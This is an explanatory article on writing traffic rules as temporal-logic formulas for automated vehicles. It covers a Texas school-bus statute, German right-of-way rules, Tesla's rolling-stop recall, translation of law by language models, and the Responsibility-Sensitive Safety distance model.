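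Robustness also depends only on the worst moment. A car that reaches 14.5 metres per second once and a car that drives at 14.5 all day both score −0.6. Other measures account for timing, including one that Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, which combines the size of a violation with its timing. They still prefer STL to LTL for planning, because a program searching for a better path needs a measure of whether it is getting closer to satisfying the formula.

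### A school bus rule from the Texas statute

Section 545.066 of the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code* applies to a driver who approaches, from either direction, a school bus that has stopped to pick up or drop off a student. If the bus is operating its visual signal, the driver must stop before reaching it. He or she "may not proceed until" the bus moves again, the bus driver signals to go on, or the visual signal ends. A simple draft of the formula is:

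G [bus stopped and signalling ⇒ (ego vehicle does not pass U release)]

"Release" is true when any of the three conditions for proceeding holds. The draft differs from the statute in several ways.

- The statute exempts a driver on a separate roadway from the one the bus is on. A physical barrier separates two roadways, but a left-turn lane on its own does not. On a controlled-access highway, a driver also need not stop for a bus in a loading zone where pedestrians may not cross.
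- The draft applies to a car that is already level with the bus when the signal comes on, whereas the statute covers only approaching drivers. But a car 5 metres short of the bus at 50 kilometres per hour is still approaching, and it cannot stop in time. The section has no exception for this car, so engineers have to decide whether to add one.
- The statute forbids a driver to "proceed", and the draft forbids only passing. A car that stops and then creeps forward satisfies the draft. If engineers forbid all movement after the first stop, however, a car that stops 50 metres back can never close up.
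- The draft mishandles the bus driver's signal. Suppose the driver waves the car on at second 10, and the car passes at second 13 with the lights still flashing, which is legal. "Always" applies the rule afresh in every row. At second 11 the bus is still signalling and nobody is waving, so the draft forbids passing until there is another release.

The last problem needs an operator that refers to the past. "p since q" is true if q was true at some earlier moment and p has been true ever since. The release condition can then be "the bus has stayed stopped and signalling since its driver waved", which remains true while the car drives past.

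"Until" causes a further problem. Suppose a recording lasts 60 seconds, the signal comes on at second 20, and the car stops and is still waiting when the recording ends. The car has done everything right. Yet "p until q" requires q to happen, and no release happened within the recording, so the formula is false. Logicians call this operator strong until. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (2026) defines the alternative, weak until (W), as true if p stays true either until q happens or to the end of the trace. With weak until, the waiting car satisfies the rule:

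G [approaching, bus stopped and signalling, not exempt ⇒ (ego vehicle does not pass W release)]

Weak until is the right choice here because the bus driver controls when the release comes. Strong until suits goals that the car can reach by itself, such as "keep the hazard lights on until the car has stopped at the roadside", where a car that never stops should fail.

Engineers can avoid the choice by writing the rule entirely about the past, for example "whenever the ego vehicle passes a stopped, signalling bus, the bus driver has waved it on". Bensalem and colleagues write their specifications in this style. A runtime monitor can then determine at every row whether the car has broken the rule so far, without waiting for later rows.

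None of these versions ever requires the car to drive on, and neither does the statute, which describes only when a driver may proceed. To stop a car from waiting indefinitely behind an empty bus, engineers would have to add their own rule, such as "if the way is clear after a release, move off within ten seconds".

### When the bus is never detected

An "if … then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the bus rule holds in every row of a trace with no school bus. If the predicates come from the car's software, the rule also holds when that software fails to detect a bus. The car could then drive past boarding children at full speed without the monitor reporting a violation. A wrong answer from a person has the same effect, as when the remote assistant in Austin told the car that it was not facing a school bus with active signals.

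Formulas that hold in this empty way are "vacuously" satisfied. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) studies this problem in systems trained by reinforcement learning. In one example, a program must cross a frozen lake, drawn as a grid, without falling into a hole. If it steps on a certain square, it must later visit another square to "reset". Two routes reach the goal in eight moves, but one avoids the square that triggers the reset rule, so the rule never applies. The standard measures, success rate and reward, are identical for the two routes. Similarly, a robotaxi that learned to avoid streets near schools in the afternoon would have a perfect record of following rules about school buses.

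Bacchiani tests for vacuity by making part of the formula impossible and checking whether the trace still satisfies it. In the bus rule, an engineer could replace "ego vehicle does not pass" with a statement that is never true. A trace in which the car waited for a signalling bus would then fail, while a trace without a bus would still pass because the rule never applied. Bacchiani's vacuity score is the share of successful traces that still pass after the replacement. If 1,000 simulated drives satisfy the bus rule and only 20 of them include a signalling bus, the score is 0.98, and only those 20 drives show the car obeying the rule.

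The test cannot tell whether there was no bus or the car failed to detect one if both cases leave the same trace. To tell them apart, engineers need a record of the buses that does not come from the car's own perception. Bensalem and colleagues use separate symbols for the objects that exist and the objects that the detector reports. One of their formulas requires that, for every pedestrian within a set range, the detector reports a pedestrian in almost the same place. Engineers could write the same formula for school buses and check it alongside the traffic rule, most easily in a simulator.

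### What plain STL handles badly

Plain STL cannot refer to one particular object among several. Suppose two school buses are stopped on the same street, and the driver of the nearer one waves the car on. If the predicates refer only to "a bus" and "a driver", the rule no longer requires the car to wait for the other bus either. Engineers can write a separate copy of the rule for each bus, but they don't know in advance how many buses, cars and pedestrians a drive will include.

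First-order temporal logic can express rules about individual road users with the quantifiers "for every" and "there exists". For example, a rule can state "for every school bus b, if b is stopped and signalling, do not pass b until b releases the car". Bensalem and colleagues use such a logic, and Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) does something similar for the outputs of object detectors. A single signal such as "distance to the nearest object" may be enough for simple rules, but it fails when a rule has to follow the same road user over time, as when the car must yield to whoever reached the junction first.

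Spatial relations are awkward too. "The other car is in the lane to my left" has to be written as a calculation with coordinates, which is long on a curved road. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) divides a highway into a grid of cells and adds the operators Front, Back, Left and Right, along with names for vehicles, such as SV for the ego vehicle and POV for another one. The formula "@SV Left (not POV)" means "there is a cell to the left of the ego vehicle, and the other vehicle is not in it". The formula is much shorter than the coordinate calculation, but the logic gives each position only to the nearest cell. It therefore cannot express a gap of 1.5 metres, and it suits decisions about lanes better than decisions about braking.

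Grover and colleagues propose another logic for specifying the shape of a path. Their example is a robot that moves gradually closer to a wall to get round an obstacle. In STL, an engineer has to approximate this path with a series of boxes, each giving the permitted distances for one second. The basic unit of their fuzzy-path logic is a whole path, together with how far the robot may stray from it at each moment. The permitted deviation can be larger in a wide corridor than in a narrow one.

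STL also treats every measurement as exact. Suppose the car's best estimate of its distance to a pedestrian is 2.5 metres, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The estimate satisfies the rule "more than 2 metres", but the probability that the real distance does is only about 95%. Probabilistic logics put this probability into the formula. In Chance Constrained Temporal Logic (C2TL), engineers can require the distance to exceed 2 metres with a probability of at least 99%. This car fails that requirement. Probabilistic STL and Gaussian Distribution Temporal Logic (GDTL) have similar thresholds.

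Requiring a 99% probability in each row is far weaker than requiring it for the whole drive. If a minute of driving has 600 rows and the errors in them were independent, a car that only just met the requirement in each row would have about a 0.2% chance of keeping its distance for the whole minute. Real errors tend to persist from row to row, so the true probability would be higher, but the formula alone is not enough to calculate it. The accuracy of the probabilities also depends on the accuracy of the error model.

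### Whether people can check the formulas

Each extension makes the language harder, and people have to check that a formula means what the law or the customer intended. Researchers often describe formal specifications as easy for humans to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, examined 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic and found that none had tested the claim on anyone except the authors. They then ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

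Each case gave the participants a starting position in a grid game of capture the flag and an STL specification for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, by bringing the flag home without running into a red player. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed a losing plan. Each person judged 30 cases, some shown as raw formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees.

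On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, compared with about 33% for random guessing among three answers. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The format made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle.

Participants also made the more dangerous error more often. They usually recognised a valid specification, but when one allowed the blue team to lose, they missed this more than half the time. Siu and colleagues suspect that people look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. A reviewer would make the same mistake by reading the school bus formula and picturing only a car that waits correctly. The reviewer also needs to consider a car that satisfies the formula because it never detected the bus.

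Siu and a mostly different team tried to help people do better in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024). In a similar game, 55 adults each judged ten specifications. A control group just answered. The others first had to draw routes that satisfied the specification, either three that won or one that lost, and for some of them software rejected any route that broke it. The control group got 62% right, those who drew routes without feedback 66%, and those with feedback 67%, but these differences were not significant. The overall average of 65% is not evidence of progress since the earlier study, because participants now had only two answers to choose from and could get 50% by guessing. Without feedback, 34% of the routes people drew did not satisfy the specification.

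Halder and colleagues respond that in engineering practice, experts write the specifications or algorithms derive them from data. That is a fair point about these studies, since most participants were members of the public and a game on a grid differs from a traffic law. But experts also make mistakes. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested 29 researchers who had used LTL before, most of whom worked in formal methods. They got 15% of the translations from LTL into English wrong, and 28% of those from English into LTL. Two groups of students, who had taken a course that covered LTL, got 47% of the translations from English into LTL wrong.

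The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". Without its G, the school bus rule would apply only to the first row of the trace, when the car is probably still in its depot. When reading formulas, participants often confused strong and weak until, including half of the larger student group, nine of the eleven students in the smaller one, and two of the researchers.

Similar mistakes appear in published papers. Bensalem and colleagues describe one of their example formulas in English as forbidding the car to move during the 0.3 seconds after it identifies a stop sign. The formula actually forbids the car to be moving if it identified a stop sign more than 0.3 seconds ago and has not stopped since. A car that identified the sign 0.1 seconds ago and is still moving therefore breaks the English rule but satisfies the formula.

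Computers can help by producing cases for people to judge. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing reviewers traces with very low positive robustness, which only just satisfy the formula, because these are likely to include behaviour that nobody wanted. They have not tested whether this helps. One of their participants independently used a similar method, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the specification would prevent it.

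## Turning traffic law into formal rules

Traffic law already specifies how the whole vehicle must behave, but legislators wrote it for people, and it leaves a lot to the judgement of drivers and courts. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) attributes this vagueness partly to the need for courts to be able to decide cases with little evidence. An automated car records the traffic around it, so engineers can hold it to a more exact standard, but they first have to work out what that standard is.

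An earlier project divides this work into two parts. In 2017, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, used "codification" for turning a legal sentence into a formula, and "concretisation" for defining the formula's predicates in terms of positions and speeds. They consider concretisation the harder part. One of their examples comes from the German road traffic regulations, the StVO, which require a driver who has overtaken to return to the right lane "as soon as possible". They codified this as:

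G [merging ⇔ safe to return]

The double arrow means each side is true exactly when the other is. "Safe to return" means the car has left enough room for the overtaken vehicle to stop behind it in an emergency. Rizaldi and colleagues wrote their definitions in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and generated the checking code from those definitions. The proofs show that the code matches the definitions, but lawyers have to judge whether the definitions match the law.

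Rizaldi and colleagues then checked one simulated overtaking manoeuvre, and it broke the rule because at some point it was safe to return and the car was not starting to merge. The formula is almost impossible to satisfy as written, because "merging" is true only at the moment the car touches the lane line, but it usually stays safe to return after that. The manoeuvre passed when they weakened the rule to "merge only if it is safe to return". However, the weaker rule no longer requires the car to return "as soon as possible", so a car could stay in the left lane indefinitely without breaking it. They suggest using a logic with time limits instead, which would require someone to choose how many seconds count as "soon".

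### A priority rule, from statute to formula

Maierhofer and colleagues formalize traffic law in four steps. They collect the legal sources, write a concrete interpretation in ordinary language, define the predicates, and write the formula. The second step lets lawyers check the interpretation before the team translates it into logic. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) applies the method to intersections, and its right-of-way rule illustrates all four steps.

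The sources are the StVO's provisions on priority and traffic signs, its general duties towards other road users, a legal commentary, and a ruling by the higher regional court in Schleswig. Lawyers at the University of Würzburg also advised. In concrete terms, the ego vehicle may not enter an intersection if it will endanger another vehicle that has the right of way.

Two parts of that sentence need definitions. For "right of way", the researchers give each traffic sign a number. A stop sign gets 1, a give-way sign 2, a junction with no sign 3, and a priority road 5 for vehicles going straight on. The vehicle with the higher number has priority. "Endanger" is harder to define. Their definition uses the area where the two vehicles' paths cross, and the ego vehicle endangers the other if any of these things happens:

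- The other vehicle is in the crossing area less than 1 second after the ego vehicle was there.
- The ego vehicle is in the crossing area less than half a second after the other vehicle was there.
- While the ego vehicle is in the crossing area, the other vehicle is within 15 metres behind it and slowing by at least 1 metre per second every second.

Slightly simplified, the formula is then:

G [other vehicle has priority ⇒ (ego vehicle not in the intersection or G(ego vehicle does not endanger it))]

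The researchers list the thresholds as "user-defined", and the values chosen affect which manoeuvres break the rule. Suppose the ego vehicle pulls slowly out of a side street while a car on the priority road approaches at 50 kilometres per hour. The other driver starts braking 40 metres away, slows by 6 metres per second every second, and stops after about 16 metres. The ego vehicle has forced the other driver to stop but has kept the rule, because all the braking happened more than 15 metres away. But if a driver 10 metres away slows down to look for a parking space, the ego vehicle breaks the rule. A threshold longer than 15 metres would catch more forced stops, but also more braking that the ego vehicle didn't cause.

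The last step is to check the rules against real traffic. The researchers used drone recordings from two German intersections and found that almost all drivers obeyed the priority rule. Because recordings may not contain every situation, they added hand-made scenes, including one in which a car fails to give way. Their rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and police officers, and assume that the ego vehicle has a clear view. The formula also depends on where each vehicle is turning, which is known in a recording but which a car on the road has to predict.

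### How often recorded drivers broke the rules

The 2020 motorway rules gave much worse results. Maierhofer and colleagues checked them on more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them from another set of German drone recordings. Each recording lasts only a few seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | 94.93% |
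| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.17% |
| Do not impede the traffic flow | 99.79% |
| Do not stop, turn round or reverse | 100% |
| Form an emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All of these rules | 36.56% |

Within a few seconds, 63% of the vehicles broke at least one rule. The violation rates for the separate rules add up to about 65%, so at most about 2% of vehicles broke more than one. The vehicles that followed too closely were nearly all different from the ones that drove too fast, perhaps because a driver stuck behind another vehicle cannot speed.

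The safe-distance result probably reflects how people drive. The researchers assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which suits a computer but is much too short for a person. With the 1 second that Rizaldi and colleagues used in their example, the required gap at 30 metres per second would be 21 metres longer, and even more drivers would have failed.

The speed result is harder to interpret because the rule has no tolerance. The rule combines the posted limit with a limit for the type of vehicle, which is 80 kilometres per hour for trucks. A truck at 81 therefore counts the same as a car 50 over the limit, though police and courts might treat the two very differently.

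High compliance can also be misleading. A vehicle impedes the traffic flow only if it is driving at least 15 metres per second (54 km/h) slower than it could, so unsurprisingly almost every vehicle complied. The 100% scores are even less informative. No vehicle in the recordings stopped, turned round or met congestion, so the emergency-lane rule was satisfied only because it never applied.

Vacuous compliance also inflates the stop-sign result at the intersections, where about 90% of vehicles kept the rule. Most of the recorded vehicles never passed a stop sign, so they could not break it. If only a fifth passed one, for example, half of those drivers broke the rule. Many violators rolled through slowly, and others stopped on the line or just after it.

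But the stop-sign formula is stricter than the text of the sign, which requires a driver to stop and give way. It requires the car to stand still for three seconds within a metre of the line, so a driver who stops completely for two seconds and then gives way correctly violates it. The published figures do not separate these drivers from the ones who never stopped, so we can't tell how much of the 10% comes from bad driving and how much from the choice of three seconds.

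### Exceptions, overlaps and changes in the law

Another difficulty, besides vague words, is that many rules have exceptions, which the law may put in another section or not write down at all. The usual method is to put each exception into the "if" part of the formula. For example, *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Maierhofer et al., 2020) requires a safe distance only if the vehicle ahead has not cut in during the last three seconds, because a driver who cuts in just ahead makes the gap too short through no fault of the ego vehicle.

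This method works only for exceptions that somebody has thought of. If a police officer waves the ego vehicle through a red light, Maierhofer and colleagues' traffic-light rule counts this as a violation because it leaves out police signals. An alternative is deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions. According to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), early work in this logic treated laws as obligations that a driver could sometimes justifiably break.

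Several provisions can also apply at the same moment, and engineers who translated each one separately would miss how they interact. In Germany, a green arrow sign allows drivers to turn right at a red light after stopping, so the traffic-light rule needs an exception for the sign. The car must still stop and then give way to everyone else, so the researchers give the sign the lowest priority number, 0. On motorways, the rule against abrupt braking could stop a car from restoring its safe distance after another vehicle cuts in, so Maierhofer and colleagues lift that rule while the distance is too short.

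Traffic laws also differ between countries, and speed limits and other rules can vary between cities in the same country. Many countries base their laws on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, but Maierhofer and colleagues found it less concrete than national law and therefore harder to formalise. Predicates such as "passing a stop line" can be used anywhere, but the priority numbers apply only to German signs.

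Finally, legislators amend the law. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* that an amendment takes effect on a specific date and that automated vehicles have to switch to the new rule promptly. Engineers also have to keep the old version, because an investigator checking a past recording needs the law that applied when it was made.

### Learning the rules from drivers

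Engineers can infer thresholds from recorded driving instead of choosing them by hand, using the specification mining that researchers also apply to detectors. They start with a template that contains an unknown value, such as "the car stands still for at least c seconds before it crosses the stop line". A program then finds the values of c for which the recorded drives satisfy the rule.

Suppose engineers have recordings of 100 drivers at a stop sign. Sixty stop for one to four seconds, and forty roll through. If the engineers want a rule that 95% of the drivers keep, the program has to set c, the minimum stopping time, to zero, and the learned rule no longer requires a stop. Any higher value gives a rule that at least forty of the drivers broke. The recordings don't show which rule is right. Similarly, a safe-distance threshold that 95% of drivers on German motorways met would be shorter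 than the one Maierhofer and colleagues derived from the law.

Programs can learn the structure of a rule as well as its numbers. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) mentions research on learning whole STL formulas from behaviour. A program can use robustness scores to adjust a formula in small steps until acceptable drives score above zero and unacceptable ones below. Someone must first label the drives as acceptable or unacceptable, which requires a standard for judging them.

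Learned rules are more useful for predicting other drivers. Mehdipour and colleagues combine traffic rules in STL with a neural network to predict what nearby vehicles will do and how much each rule matters. Violations in the data are valuable for this purpose, because a car that predicts everyone will stop at stop signs will sometimes be wrong. Recorded driving can also help with provisions that refer to ordinary traffic, such as the German exception that lets a driver pass a queue on the right at "only slightly higher speed". Maierhofer and colleagues set "slightly higher" at 20 kilometres per hour, and recordings could show whether that is typical.

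### Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla once deliberately wrote the custom of rolling through stop signs into its software. The function appeared in October 2020 in the test version of Full Self-Driving, which still relied on hand-written driving commands. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) lists the seven conditions under which the car drove through without stopping. The driver had to have enabled the function. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop, be moving at less than 5.6 miles per hour, and detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

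This rule is precise and, like the German formulas, has an exception in its "if" part, but traffic law does not contain that exception. The top speed of 5.6 miles per hour (2.5 metres per second) is 25 times the speed that Maierhofer and colleagues count as standing still.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the function, writing that "there were no safety issues" and that the car slowed to about 2 miles per hour and continued only if the view was clear (Insurance Journal, 2022). Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries related to it. The German recordings show that human drivers do the same thing, and a car that stops completely may surprise the driver behind.

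But the exception had the same weakness as the school bus formula, because the car kept rolling if the software failed to detect a cyclist. A car that always stops has more time to detect a cyclist it missed at first. Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then decided to recall 53,822 vehicles. It disabled the function with a software update.

A year later, Tesla recalled nearly 363,000 vehicles over Full Self-Driving's unsafe behaviour, which again included not coming to a complete stop at intersections (Fortune, 2023). In 2022, the regulator could read a list of conditions for the rolling stop, and Tesla could switch the function off. But an end-to-end network that learns from human drivers could pick up the rolling stop without anyone deciding to allow it. Developers would then have to find the behaviour by checking the car's traces against a stop-sign rule, and remove it by changing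 the training.

### Translation by language models

Jian and colleagues say that formalising laws by hand is labour-intensive, hard to scale and costly to maintain. Several groups have therefore tried to automate it with large language models. *TR2MTL* (2024), an early example, translates traffic rules into metric temporal logic.

Jian and colleagues start with a different problem, finding the provisions that apply to a given scene. They divided four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions. They also built a taxonomy of traffic scenarios with 227 nodes, such as "T-intersection", and labelled each provision by hand with the nodes it refers to. A language model then classifies each pair of provision and node by whether the provision describes that kind of scene. The researchers trained a short sequence of numbers for each node to add to the model's input, and left the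 model itself unchanged.

The method had an average precision (the share of the model's labels that are correct) of 0.763 and a recall (the share of the correct labels that the model finds) of 0.953. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.804. The best of the other methods, in which the model looked up passages from an official document on scenario categories, had an F1 score of 0.513.

The remaining errors could matter a great deal because the system retrieves a provision only if the scene has all of the provision's labels. If the model wrongly adds "intersection" to a rule about traffic lights, the system will not retrieve that rule at a light in the middle of a block. On average, about a quarter of the labels were wrongly added. A missing label instead makes a provision apply too widely.

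A language model then sorts the retrieved provisions into mandatory behaviour, which the car must carry out, and prohibitive behaviour, which it must avoid. It looks for words such as "should" and "not allowed", then extracts the behaviour. Jian and colleagues compared the results with requirements they had written by hand for 896 kinds of scene. The F1 score for matching words was 0.733 for mandatory behaviour and 0.772 for prohibitive behaviour, about twice the scores of the best other methods.

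Those scores measure similarity of wording, not of meaning. "Keep at least 50 metres from the vehicle ahead" shares eight of its nine words with "Keep at least 100 metres from the vehicle ahead", so it would score 0.89 even though it halves the distance. The results are also ordinary text, so a computer cannot check them against a trace until somebody has defined their terms.

Some evidence suggests that the approach is useful in practice. Jian and colleagues used it to build a monitor and tested 20 automated driving systems in scenes designed to provoke violations. The monitor detected illegal lane-marking crossings by 85% of the systems. Experts confirmed that the reported violations were real, but this does not show how many the monitor missed.

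In *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026), four generators (two language models at two settings each) translate the same legal text into LTL formulas. A program compares the formulas and finds traces that some allow and others forbid. A language model then judges which of these traces the text permits, and the generators use its answers to revise their formulas. This makes good use of the models because judging one example is easier than writing a correct formula.

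The researchers tried the method on 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words. The generators' first formulas had the same meaning for only 25% of the sections, compared with 87% for a standard set of robot instructions that average nine words. After the revisions, the method produced a usable formula for 106 sections. For each formula, human reviewers checked whether one of the shortest traces that broke it also broke the law. It did in 89 cases, or 84%.

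Saha and colleagues call this a necessary condition because a formula that fails is certainly wrong, but one that passes may still allow illegal driving, which the test cannot detect. One of their own examples has this problem. Virginia drivers must pull over for an emergency vehicle as quickly as conditions permit and stay there until it has passed. The formula requires the car to do so "eventually". A car could satisfy this formula by driving in front of an ambulance for three minutes, then parking at the roadside after the ambulance had turned onto another road.

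Another safeguard is to have the software withhold doubtful translations. Wang and colleagues score each formula by translating it back into English and comparing it with the original, and by checking whether repeated translations agree. Their system withholds any formula that scores worse than a cut-off, which is set using examples with known correct translations so that the chance of accepting a wrong formula stays below a chosen limit. With n examples, the limit cannot be lower than 1 in n + 1. Virginia's code had only six hand-written formulas when Saha and colleagues began, so the lowest possible limit would be one in seven. For a limit of 1%, experts would have to translate at least 99 sections by hand, and those sections would have to be typical of the rest.

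A formula may be faithful to the law and still leave the hardest part, defining its terms, undone. Saha and colleagues had a language model list 352 predicates from the Virginia code, and they call gaps in this list the method's main limitation. Distances and speeds were often lost because the list had no predicates for them. The section on aggressive driving covers speeding, following too closely and ignoring lane markings, among other things, but its formula is G(not aggressive driving). A computer cannot check this formula until someone defines "aggressive driving" in terms of speeds, distances and lane positions.

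## Specifying a safe distance

Seshia and colleagues' minimum-distance rule uses the same distance at every speed. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) replace it with a distance that depends on how fast both cars are travelling and how hard each can brake. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is the most developed attempt to define a driving duty mathematically. All three worked at Mobileye, Intel's driver-assistance company.

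Tort law expects "reasonable care" from anyone whose actions could harm others, and RSS is one interpretation of that duty for drivers. It has five rules:

- Do not run into the car ahead.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on the right of way if another road user fails to give it.
- Take care where the view is limited.
- Avoid any crash that is avoidable without causing another.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof because they thought test driving could never provide enough evidence. They put the human rate of fatal accidents at one per million hours. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles of test driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Like other system-level specifications, the rules apply to a car of any design.

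### Deriving the distance

Two cars are in the same lane when the front one brakes as hard as it can. The driver or computer in the rear car takes a time ρ (rho) to react. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a rate a throughout that time, then brakes at b_rear, the weakest braking the rule allows. It covers

v_r ρ + ½ a ρ²

while reacting, where v_r is its initial speed. By then its speed is v_r + aρ, so it covers a further

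(v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_rear)

while braking. The front car, starting at speed v_f and braking at b_front, covers v_f² / (2 b_front) before it stops. The minimum safe distance is the rear car's total minus the front car's:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_rear) − v_f² / (2 b_front)

If the result is negative, d_min is zero. The formula compares only the points where the two cars stop, which is enough if the rear car brakes more weakly than the front one. In that case, once the front car is moving more slowly than the rear car, the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

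For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the reaction time is 0.5 seconds. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² (2 metres per second, every second) while reacting and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 15.25 metres while reacting, reaches 31 metres per second, and needs another 120.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.25 metres. The gap must therefore be about 79 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, its braking distance falls to 80.1 metres and the required gap to about 39 metres.

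| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 79 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 39 m |
| Reaction time is 1 second | 103 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 90 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 135 m |

The rear car cannot measure how hard the front car can brake, so b_front has to be an assumption. A higher value makes the proof cover more cars but lengthens the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values, which could differ for human and computer drivers and for dry and icy roads.

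Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds nearly 5 metres to the safe distance in the example. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run outside the vehicle, where any communication delay could lengthen the reaction time.

### Responding when the distance is lost

When a car gets closer than d_min, RSS classifies the situation as dangerous and requires a "proper response". The car breaks the rule only if it fails to respond this way. During the reaction time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate faster than a. After that, it must brake at b_rear or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops before the gap is safe, it must stay stopped. A car with a b_rear of 6 m/s² may follow more closely than one with a b_rear of 4 m/s², but it must brake harder when the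 gap becomes too short.

The proof that this works is by induction. When the gap stops being safe, it is still just long enough for the proper response, so the rear car cannot hit the front one before regaining a safe gap or stopping. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe again. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the model, stresses that the condition uses only current values. A computer can therefore check now whether the car will be able to stay safe later.

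RSS defines a safe sideways distance in a similar way. It assumes that each car accelerates towards the other during the reaction time and then brakes sideways, and it requires a small margin to remain at the end. With a reaction time of half a second, sideways acceleration and braking of 3 m/s², and a margin of 0.4 metres, two cars that start with no sideways speed must be 1.9 metres apart. But cars 1.8 metres wide, centred in adjacent 3.5-metre lanes, are only 1.7 metres apart.

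A situation is dangerous only if both the lengthwise and sideways distances are too short. With these values, two cars driving normally side by side are in a dangerous situation, but each only has to avoid drifting towards the other. The required response depends on which distance became too short last. A car that has closed up from behind must brake, whereas one that is moving over from the next lane must stop moving sideways.

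### Right of way and limited visibility

At a junction, a car with priority may drive normally as long as the other car can still stop before crossing its path. Priority does not permit a driver to hit anyone, so if a car is stuck in the junction after its light has turned red, a driver approaching on green must brake if there is enough room to stop.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set separate parameters for pedestrians. For someone standing in a residential street, they use a reaction time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². A car must then be able to stop before it comes within half a metre of the person.

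When visibility is limited, RSS lets the ego vehicle assume that hidden road users keep within reasonable speeds, which depend on the place and on who has priority. Without this assumption, the vehicle could never pull out of a side street next to a building, because it would have to allow for a hidden car approaching at any speed. It must still drive slowly enough to cope with the speeds it assumes. It may also assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not suddenly cut in front of it.

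The system is also allowed to assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. Without this assumption, a car that is travelling at 30 metres per second and brakes at 10 m/s² would always need a gap of at least 45 metres, in case the car ahead swerved and revealed a stationary one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that highway drivers often leave much smaller gaps.

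### The no-collision claim

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that a car that always responds properly will not hit another car from behind, provided that the front car never brakes harder than b_front and never reverses. They also claim that if all road users follow all the rules, there are no collisions, a result they call "utopia".

Both claims allow that a car following RSS may still crash. A car surrounded by others cannot avoid one that steers into it. If the car ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car, the ego vehicle may hit the stationary car without having broken a rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that nobody is clearly responsible for that crash, since the driver who swerved was not part of it.

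Both claims also assume that the ego vehicle knows where the other cars are. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that RSS cannot guarantee even its first rule if the perception system misses the car ahead. The software then has no distance to check, as with the undetected school bus.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a way to use RSS in a vehicle with two controllers. A complex controller drives while the gap is safe. When the gap becomes too short, a switch hands control to a simple controller that carries out the proper response. Engineers can treat the complex controller as a black box, so it could be an end-to-end network, and they would not have to prove anything about it. But the switch, like any runtime monitor, needs its own way of detecting the car ahead, which limits this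 use of RSS with learned systems.

### Checking recorded drives against RSS

Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, translated the lengthwise and sideways rules into signal temporal logic. In simplified form, the lengthwise rule is:

G [(gap safe and, in the next row, not safe) ⇒ next (proper response W gap safe)]

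W is the "weak until" operator, as in the school bus rule. The full formula splits the response into one part for the reaction time and another for the braking that follows.

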